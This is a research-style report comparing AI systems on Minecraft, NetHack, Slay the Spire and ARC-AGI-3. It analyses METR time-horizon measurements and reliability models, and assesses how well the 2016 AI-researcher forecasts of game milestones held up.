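The Minecraft systems differed in the data they learned from, the way they acted, what earned them a reward and how much computing power they used.

| System | Prior data | Interface | Rewards | Training compute | Furthest goal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3, restricted contest track, 2021 | MineRL recordings | Scrambled controls | 12 milestones | 8 million steps, one GPU | No diamond | 0 in 100 attempts |
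| WinOrGoHome, open contest track, 2021 | None reported | 20 hand-designed actions | Detailed hand-designed rewards | 2.5 billion frames | Diamond | 21% in 15 minutes |
| OpenAI curriculum agent, 2021 | None | Simplified actions | Requested items, plus a bonus for new ones | 32 GPUs for 21 days | A few diamond items | Over 5% in 5 minutes |
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | 70,000 hours of web video | Mouse and keyboard | Milestones and bulk materials | 80 GPUs for 6 days, after pretraining | Diamond pickaxe | Diamond almost 20%, pickaxe 2.5%, in 10 minutes |
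| DreamerV3, 2023 | None | One-step crafting, fast block-breaking | 12 milestones | One GPU for 9 days | Diamond | 0.4% in 30 minutes |
| Voyager, 2023 | GPT-4's pretraining | Programs, with hand-written helpers | None | None on the game | Diamond tools | 1 run in 3 |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Mouse and keyboard, with subtask prompts | 20 subtasks | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips | Diamond | 0.7% in 60 minutes |
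| Gemini 4 team, 2026 | General pretraining | Programs | None during the run | None for this run | Ender Dragon | 1 run in 1 |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because the time limits and starting conditions differ. The curriculum agent, for instance, had a 50% chance of keeping its inventory from the previous episode.

The contest figures may also be slightly too low. Hafner and colleagues had people test the original MineRL environment and found that an episode ended as soon as the player broke diamond ore, even if they hadn't yet picked up the diamond. Many successful episodes therefore earned no diamond reward. If the 2021 contest had the same flaw, WinOrGoHome's agent may have reached diamonds in more than 21 of its 100 attempts. The flaw probably had little effect on the restricted entries' scores, since they seldom got as far as an iron pickaxe.

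### Necessary or sufficient?

None of the seven ingredients below is necessary or sufficient for success. For each one, at least one system succeeds without it and at least one system that has it fails.

| Ingredient | Success without it | Failure despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | DreamerV3 found diamonds | Restricted MineRL entries found none in three years |
| World model | Video PreTraining made diamond pickaxes | DreamerV3 did worse than PPO on Montezuma's Revenge |
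| Broad pretraining | DreamerV3 found diamonds | The agent built on Gemma 3 found none in 1,000 games |
| Milestone rewards | The Gemini team killed the dragon | PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow found no diamonds |
| Simplified or code interface | Video PreTraining used a mouse and keyboard | PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow found no diamonds |
| Retrying after death | GPT-6 Astra won NetHack | The Gemini team fought the dragon for over seven hours before identifying the healing crystals |
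| Large amounts of compute | DreamerV3 used one GPU | Video PreTraining's method failed from random settings |

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. The Gemini team managed without milestone rewards, but every agent in the first table that learned Minecraft by RL earned rewards for intermediate items, so milestones may well have been necessary for those agents.

Likewise, the agents trained on Minecraft that succeeded with a mouse and keyboard had all learned from people using the same controls. GPT-6 Astra got far into the game with ordinary controls and no such training, though it did have broad pretraining.

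The entries in the world model row depend partly on how the term is defined. Video PreTraining had no separate network for predicting the game, but its policy may still have learned something about what its actions would do.

Retrying also means different things in training and in play. DreamerV3 had thousands of training episodes to learn from, although dying ended an episode. GPT-6 Astra couldn't come back to life in NetHack, but it had already played two other games.

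### Which comparisons are clean

Most comparisons between rows of the first table are confounded because the rows differ in several ways at once. Video PreTraining found diamonds far more often than DreamerV3, but it had human video, more practice and extra rewards, and its controls were harder. Experiments within a single study are more informative because researchers can change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

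The clearest evidence about rewards and task order comes from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents without human data to obtain items from a list of 107, and counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. An agent rewarded only for the requested item learned 17. A bonus for obtaining other items raised the total to 43. Restricting that bonus to items the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70, and choosing requests according to the agent's recent progress raised it to 82.

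The researchers explain the gain from choosing requests with a simple model. Suppose an agent can learn each task only after mastering the one before it. If the program picks among $N$ tasks at random, only $1/N$ of the agent's practice goes to the task it is ready to learn. With 107 tasks in a single chain, that share would be less than 1%. Minecraft's items form a branching tree, so random selection wastes less practice than in the model, but the same problem applies.

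Each version trained for 21 days on 32 GPUs. The simplest one stopped improving early, so more computing power alone probably wouldn't have helped it much. The researchers plotted only one run of each version, although they report that results varied little between runs. They tuned the size of the bonus separately for each method, and the restricted bonus was ten times as large as the original, so the step from 43 to 70 reflects both the restriction and the larger bonus.

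A smaller experiment in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had a similar result. An agent had to find a target in a Minecraft maze of four rooms separated by lava and walls. It made no progress when it trained only on that maze, but it learned the maze to an acceptable level when it started with a single room and worked through three intermediate stages.

The cleanest comparison for judging the effect of demonstrations is between Video PreTraining's randomly initialized and pretrained agents. Only the pretrained agent had a penalty for drifting from its original policy, so the comparison tests pretraining and the penalty together. But the penalty could hardly have helped the random agent, which had no useful behavior to preserve.

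Dreamer 4's imitation agents allow a fairly clean comparison between world models and broad pretraining, because they all learned to act from the same recordings. Gemma 3 was pretrained with far more data and computing power than the Minecraft world model, yet the agent built on it made fewer iron pickaxes. Knowledge of Minecraft apparently helped more than broad knowledge in choosing key presses. The result is much weaker evidence about language models that play by writing programs, because the agents in this test only had to predict a player's next actions.

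Faldor and colleagues describe a single setup, so we can't separate the effects of pretraining, the code interface, teamwork and retries. Comparing their result with Voyager's narrows the possibilities a little. Both systems used Mineflayer, and Voyager had more hand-written help, so the interface alone can't explain why the Gemini team got so much further. The newer model, the longer run and the three extra players are all plausible reasons.

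### How one ingredient can replace another

Before an agent can learn from a reward, it has to reach that reward, usually more than once. Suppose each attempt reaches the next reward with probability $q$, and the agent needs about $K$ successes to learn from them. In $N$ attempts it can expect $Nq$ successes, so learning gets going when

$$Nq \ge K.$$

A method that makes success ten times as likely then helps as much as ten times the practice. Demonstrations and pretraining raise $q$ by making sensible actions more likely. A simpler interface raises it by reducing the number of actions that must go right, and milestone rewards raise it by bringing the next reward closer. More computing power raises $N$, and a world model can have a similar effect by adding simulated practice.

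To see how large these effects can be, suppose an untrained agent gets each step of a twelve-step task right 10% of the time and needs 100 successes to learn.

| Help available | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | $100 / 0.1^{12} = 10^{14}$ |
| Reward only at the end, with demonstrations that raise each step to 50% | $100 / 0.5^{12} \approx 410{,}000$ |
| Reward after every step, no demonstrations | $12 \times 100 / 0.1 = 12{,}000$ |

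The last row assumes that the agent performs each step reliably after learning it. Real tasks are messier, but the example shows how demonstrations or milestones could each make a hopeless search feasible. The Video PreTraining agent made more than a million attempts, enough for either of the last two rows but far too few for the first.

This helps to explain how WinOrGoHome and Video PreTraining could reach similar diamond rates by such different routes.

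More computing power can also replace some practice. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of DreamerV3 with 12 million to 400 million parameters on two tasks outside Minecraft. Larger versions scored higher and needed less play to learn. Training more often on each stored experience had a similar effect.

A code interface replaces many small decisions with fewer, larger ones. At 20 actions a second, four players at keyboards would have made about 7.8 million decisions in the 27 hours that the Gemini team took to kill the dragon. The Gemini agents called their model roughly 24,000 times. Mineflayer handled the details of walking and digging, while the model supplied the knowledge needed to write useful programs. The interface would have been of little use without that knowledge, because an agent that typed random characters would almost never produce a program that ran.

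A missing ingredient is therefore a less reliable barrier to a capability than it looks. Someone who judged in 2021 that long Minecraft tasks required human demonstrations would have been right for some time about agents using a mouse and keyboard, but wrong about agents with easier controls.

### Limits to substitution

More computing power helps little when success requires a long, precise sequence of actions. Doubling compute roughly doubles the number of attempts, but each extra action that must go right can cut the chance of success by half or more. The Video PreTraining agent had more than 20 years of practice in Minecraft. An agent that decided whether to press attack by flipping a coin would need, on average, over 100 million times that much practice to collect one log.

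A prior also has to help at the step where the agent is stuck. Baker and colleagues found that their model made 213 times as many crafting tables after fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses, and 2.5 times as many after fine-tuning on early-game videos. In preliminary experiments, though, RL eventually worked better when it started from the early-game model. The house builders mostly used wood, sand and dirt, so imitating them may have made the model less likely to smelt iron and reach the later reward.

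An agent must also retain useful habits until it needs them. The Video PreTraining agent lost them when the researchers removed the drift penalty, and Kanitscheider and colleagues saw similar forgetting in agents that had never imitated people. One version of their curriculum favoured only items on which the agent was improving. When the agent got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum assigned them more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and forgot how to obtain items underground. It later relearned this quickly, then forgot again. The best version also favoured items on which the agent was getting worse, which prevented these cycles.

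An agent can reach a reward without reaching it reliably. DreamerV3 had enough help to find diamonds but still failed in more than 99% of episodes at the end of training. Imitation can make the early steps reliable without getting an agent to the end. Before its imagined practice, Dreamer 4 made stone pickaxes in 89% of games but found no diamonds in 1,000. With that practice, it found seven. If the two versions were equally likely to find diamonds, all seven would come from the same version about once in 64 comparisons, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that practice helped with the last step.

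The formula also leaves out knowledge that an agent has but fails to use, as probably happened with the healing crystals. More attempts at the dragon didn't lead to a win until one of the Gemini agents realized that the crystals were healing it.

### Priors or experience

Researchers disagree about which of these ingredients will matter most in future. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues that RL has finally begun to generalise across very different tasks. Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's priors, and holds that researchers spent years on algorithms when the missing part was a good prior from language pretraining. Yao's recipe combines language pretraining, scale and reasoning before acting.

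In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next large gains to come from agents that acquire superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience" instead of human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat top human players at Go, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern RL. The Decoder, a technology news site, links their essay to Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson", which holds that methods relying on computation and little built-in knowledge eventually beat those based on human insight. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

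The Minecraft results strongly support Yao's emphasis on priors. In Video PreTraining, which used ordinary controls, reinforcement learning made almost no progress when it started from random weights, but it produced an agent that made diamond pickaxes when it started from a pretrained model. WinOrGoHome's agent found diamonds with a 2017 algorithm after the team redesigned the environment, which also fits the view that researchers paid too much attention to algorithms.

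The evidence for language pretraining specifically is less direct. Video PreTraining's prior came from Minecraft videos, and Dreamer 4's world model was a better starting point than Gemma 3. Voyager and the Gemini team are the main evidence for language, but nobody can test those systems without their language knowledge. Algorithms also mattered. DreamerV3 found diamonds but PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow did not, although all four had the same environment and no human recordings.

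DreamerV3 and the curriculum agents support Silver and Sutton's claim that experience can replace human recordings, but these agents didn't learn from experience alone, because people chose their rewards and simplified their controls. Human video made learning possible for the Video PreTraining agent, but most of its success came from practice. In Hafner and colleagues' later test, the imitation-only version got no further than sticks except by luck, such as finding iron in a chest. In a separate test, the version that had practised found diamonds in almost a fifth of its attempts. The two tests used different networks and time limits, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

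Go is a stronger precedent for Silver and Sutton. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero did better without them. But when a Go program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even a beginner gets a useful reward. An agent that acts at random in Minecraft can play for years without getting any reward. Removing human data is therefore likely to be easier in tasks where weak agents already succeed some of the time.

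The Gemini run doesn't settle the dispute either. The agents relied on their model's existing knowledge, but they also learned during the run by keeping notes and reusable programs, without changing the model's weights. Faldor and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the model could play a game it had never seen. An unfamiliar game with no written guides would be a better test of the two views, because an agent could still use general reasoning but would have to discover the rules and the route by playing.

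## Scores of successive models on games and long tasks

The dragon kill and the NetHack win were single successes. Testers need many attempts under the same conditions to estimate how often a system succeeds, and they need to give successive models the same test to see how quickly AI is improving.

A win rate measured over few attempts is very uncertain. If a model wins two games out of ten, its true win rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If it wins 20 out of 100, the range narrows to 13% to 29%. Telling a 20% win rate from a 30% one takes roughly 300 games per model. At the introductory price of the Gemini run, 300 attempts at the Ender Dragon would cost about $156,000 and take a single team most of a year.

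### Shorter games, more attempts

*BALROG* (2024) tests language models on six games whose simulators need little compute. A game of BabyAI takes dozens of steps, while a game of NetHack can take thousands. Testers run each model 5 to 25 times on every task, with a different random seed each time, according to the research group Epoch AI's methodology page on *BALROG*.

A model can earn partial credit in NetHack, on a scale from 0% at the start to 100% for winning. The score depends on the character's depth in the dungeon or its experience, whichever is further along. In the first results, from BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, averaging 1.57% over five runs. GPT-4o averaged 0.37%, with a standard error of 0.37 points. With five runs, the mean can equal its standard error only if four runs scored zero, so GPT-4o's entire score came from one game.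 The same was true of two other models, so their order in the ranking meant very little.

Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. It had much more favourable conditions, since it wrote its own scaffold and could read the game's source code. Even so, the best score in 2024, 1.57%, would have given a forecaster little reason to expect a win so soon.

SpireClimb, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, tests models on the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The player builds a deck while fighting up a randomly generated tower, and one death ends the run. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models were struggling to beat the game at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

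Bad luck can't explain most of the losses at the hardest setting. Amber Eye, the specialised engine that needed rewards for progress, won 90 of 100 games there with one of the game's characters. According to *Amber Eye*, its developer, 8e9f, trained the engine from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month, during which it played 13.8 million games. The engine can also examine up to 262,000 positions before each move. A general-purpose model has no such search unless it writes one itself.

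Fujiwara (2026), writing for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, describes a research paper that tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models at the game's highest difficulty. The models struggled mostly in the second half and died because they played too cautiously. This would be a typical long-horizon mistake, since its effects appear many decisions later. A player who avoids every early risk stays healthy for a while but may end up with a deck too weak for the last fights.

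An overall ranking can also hide a weak skill. In the November 2026 results of KradleBench, another game benchmark, a model came first overall, but a human expert was well ahead in combat. Other skills can make up for weak combat in an average score, but not in a task where the model must win a fight before it can continue.

### Games that are new to every player

People have written a great deal about Minecraft, NetHack and Slay the Spire, and language models have probably been trained on much of it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, removes most of this advantage. It consists of abstract, turn-based games made for the test, with no language and no need for outside knowledge. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

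People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. The best models scored below 1% in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz found these scores surprising because both models had improved on many other benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra has since scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds on games that the organisers don't publish in full. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories.

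| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored higher at the lowest effort with its earlier reasoning preserved than at maximum effort with notes alone. A tester who tried only the standard scaffold at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach nearly 100%.

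The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

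ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best person on each level. It changed the baseline because one unusually lucky game could determine it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The new baseline is easier to match, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. The change is unlikely to explain much of a rise from under 1% to 62.7%, let alone to 99.9%.

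These results weaken the argument that language models can win only the games they have read about. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games and then played them efficiently. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. In effect, it wrote a small world model in code. Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of recordings to train its world model, although it was modeling Minecraft, which is far more complicated.

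A community system called Tycho also used this approach, in that its language model can have a helper build a runnable model of the game. By July 2026 Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Those games had been available to study, so the score is weaker evidence than one on unpublished games. AI developers could also train models on the public games' general format, which could have helped with the unpublished games too.

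ARC Prize cautions that its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. We can't tell from success on them how the Gemini team would have done in Minecraft without knowing that blaze powder exists. Prior knowledge probably matters more in a large game, where discovering one recipe by trial and error could take days.

Another test is whether models improve when they play the same game repeatedly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign of learning when models replayed Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Soon afterwards, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

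### Measuring tasks by human working time

A win rate in Slay the Spire and a score on ARC-AGI-3 have no common unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is picking the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

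Professionals with about five years of experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time for each task, and used their own estimates for 21 tasks. They then ran each AI agent on each task about eight times and fitted a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time, the curve is

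$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $t = h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta = 1$. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

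The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The Gemini team's 27 hours in Minecraft are therefore not a 27-hour time horizon. Testers also can't create a long task by adding up short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up.

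The human times also depend on whose work is timed. METR's contractors had little background on each task, much like a new employee. When METR compared people on real problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that matches a contractor on an eight-hour task may save an experienced employee less than two hours.

People also failed often on the two sets of longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks is therefore closer to human reliability than it seems.

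### Recent estimates and their errors

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Using these tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full period, but every 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year at the slower rate and 6.9 at the faster one, so any extrapolation depends heavily on the starting date.

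Measurements of the newest models have become much less precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, an increase that would take almost 16 months at the recent rate of growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of them are guesses, and that the best models already solve nearly everything in the suite.

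In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single estimate, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. That reasoning is weaker once the best models reach the limit of what the suite can measure, since the error then affects the newest estimates more than the older ones.

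*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could go from 3 to 30 minutes quickly without improving much, and a forecaster who treated every doubling as an equal gain would overestimate their rate of improvement over that range.

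METR published new results on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

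### From half the time to nearly always

Many uses of AI need far more than a 50% success rate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025).

Ord's model assumes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task that it has survived so far. It is the continuous version of multiplying the success rates in a chain. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

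$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

Each additional $T$ halves the chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, we solve $2^{-t/T} = 0.8$:

$$t = T \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,T.$$

The same calculation with 0.99 gives about $0.014\,T$. A model with a two-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

The table compares this model with METR's logistic curve. The curve's $\beta$ is set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found.

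| Chance of success | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 26 hours |

Under constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is between a sixth and a quarter. The constant-hazard model gets the general shape right but is too optimistic about short tasks and may be too pessimistic about long ones. The possible error on long tasks matters when a single success is enough, because the constant-hazard and measured curves differ by a factor of almost four at the 10% horizon. Neither curve is based on much data at the extremes.

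Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of the mismatch. METR cites GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had carried the same constant hazard, six runs would all have had the same result on only 3% to 7% of them. Whether GPT-5 succeeded therefore depended largely on which task it was given.

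Recovery from mistakes changes the picture in another way. Suppose an agent makes serious mistakes at a steady rate but corrects a share $r$ of them before they ruin the task. Its hazard falls to $1 - r$ times the original, so its horizon grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

An agent that corrects 90% of its mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long as one that corrects none. Correcting 95% doubles that length, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The Gemini team could win despite 605 deaths because it recovered from nearly all of them.

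There is some evidence that better recovery from mistakes contributed to the growth in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and the newer o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts show how each model tended to fail but not how often.

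Small gains in accuracy have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), consider a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't correct its mistakes. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

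Improving a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% would let it complete tasks ten times as long, although the gain would look trivial on a test of those steps. Sinha and colleagues also found that models became more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own errors. The chance of a mistake at each step then rises as the task goes on, which counteracts the benefit of recovering from errors.

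### Work without an automatic score

METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a program can score the answers. In the 2025 study, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources, than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

Paid freelance work is a harder test of whether such gains carry over. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

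In late 2025, models had time horizons of several hours on METR's software tasks but still failed almost all of the freelance projects. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat those horizons as a measure of work in general, or to conclude from the 2.5% success rate that freelance work was far out of reach. Success rates tend to rise slowly at first and faster in the middle. On the logistic curve in the table above, doubling a model's horizon raises a success rate of 2.5% to only about 4.5%, but raises one of 41% to about 56%.

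Other tests of ordinary work have given worse results. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Tasks in an earlier round had ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is compatible with 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because the index gives credit for each project separately, while an employee has to do acceptable work on nearly every task.

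METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes models' better performance in coding and maths partly to training, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. This is again the problem of sparse reward, because a researcher may need months to find out whether a new line of work was worth starting, and a model trained on such choices would have to wait as long for its reward.

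## Forecasts made in advance and how they fared

Forecasting further ahead than current scores allow also requires judgement, and some forecasters have published dates years in advance. A forecast can be wrong about whether AI will ever do something, when, or by what method. Most published forecasts about games give only dates.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led several surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. The survey ran in May and June 2016 and got 352 responses, from 21% of those contacted. Each person considered only some of the milestones. Grace's team turned each person's answers into a curve of rising probability over time, then averaged the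 curves. The median forecast is the date when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Respondents | Median wait | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 39 | 3 years | Mid-2019 | No reported success by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 24 | 6 years | Mid-2022 | Close in 2019, but disputable |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 33 | 6.6 years | Early 2023 | Depends on the wording |
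| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 years | Early 2025 | Largely met in 2020 |
| Match a novice at a random new game within ten minutes | 44 | 12.4 years | Late 2028 | Not yet due |

AI reached the main Atari milestone about five years earlier than forecast. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard test set, including Montezuma's Revenge. But the wording of the forecast question was "all Atari games", and there are hundreds, so a strict judge could still object that the milestone hasn't been met.

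The forecast for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, is harder to score. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, point out that it did not beat the best players. The full question also required the system to play from a video of the screen. Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaStar as using video input, but it received lists of the visible units and their properties, which a human player has to work out from the picture. AlphaStar therefore never reached the milestone on a strict reading, though on a loose reading AI reached it almost three years early.

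Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had the shortest forecast of the five. *Atari early*, a follow-up post from the survey team, reports that no program had yet played it at human level. The post gives the forecast as four years, but the published table lists three. According to the post, the website of an Angry Birds AI contest cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have influenced the outcome.

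The Angry Birds forecast may not have been wrong, because the survey asked when each milestone would be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later round, defines a milestone as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Angry Birds could meet that definition for years without anyone demonstrating it, because a leading lab has little reason to work on the game.

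The 20-minute Atari milestone, one of the questions about learning quickly, requires "no game specific knowledge". That condition is sensible for an agent that starts from random weights, but a language model has probably read guides to many Atari games, and the question has no rule for that case. The last milestone, matching a novice at a random new game, does allow training on other games. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI could reach it before 2028, although those games are much simpler than most commercial games.

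### How good the forecasts were overall

Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks in March 2023, using the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability that AI will have reached milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, the score over $N$ milestones is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect Brier score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. Lengthening all their forecast times by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So up to early 2023, the group's forecasts were neither much too early nor much too late.

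They were less good at predicting which milestones would be met. If ten of 32 milestones had been met, someone who knew only that total in advance could have given each a 31% chance and also scored about 0.21. In addition, Levermore counted only public achievements, although the survey had asked whether milestones would be feasible.

### How the questions moved the answers

Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The two question formats are logically equivalent, but in 2016 Grace and colleagues found that the format affected the answers to all their forecasting questions.

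The effect was large in the 2023 survey. The median forecast for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years among respondents who named years and 34 among those who named probabilities. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the combined median even further, from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues call this surprising, because a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

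No one knows which version of the question gives better forecasts, so the researchers average them. In 2016 only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, or about a dozen per version if they split evenly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that it takes judgement calls to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. A game forecast of six years could easily have been four or nine with different respondents or a different method.

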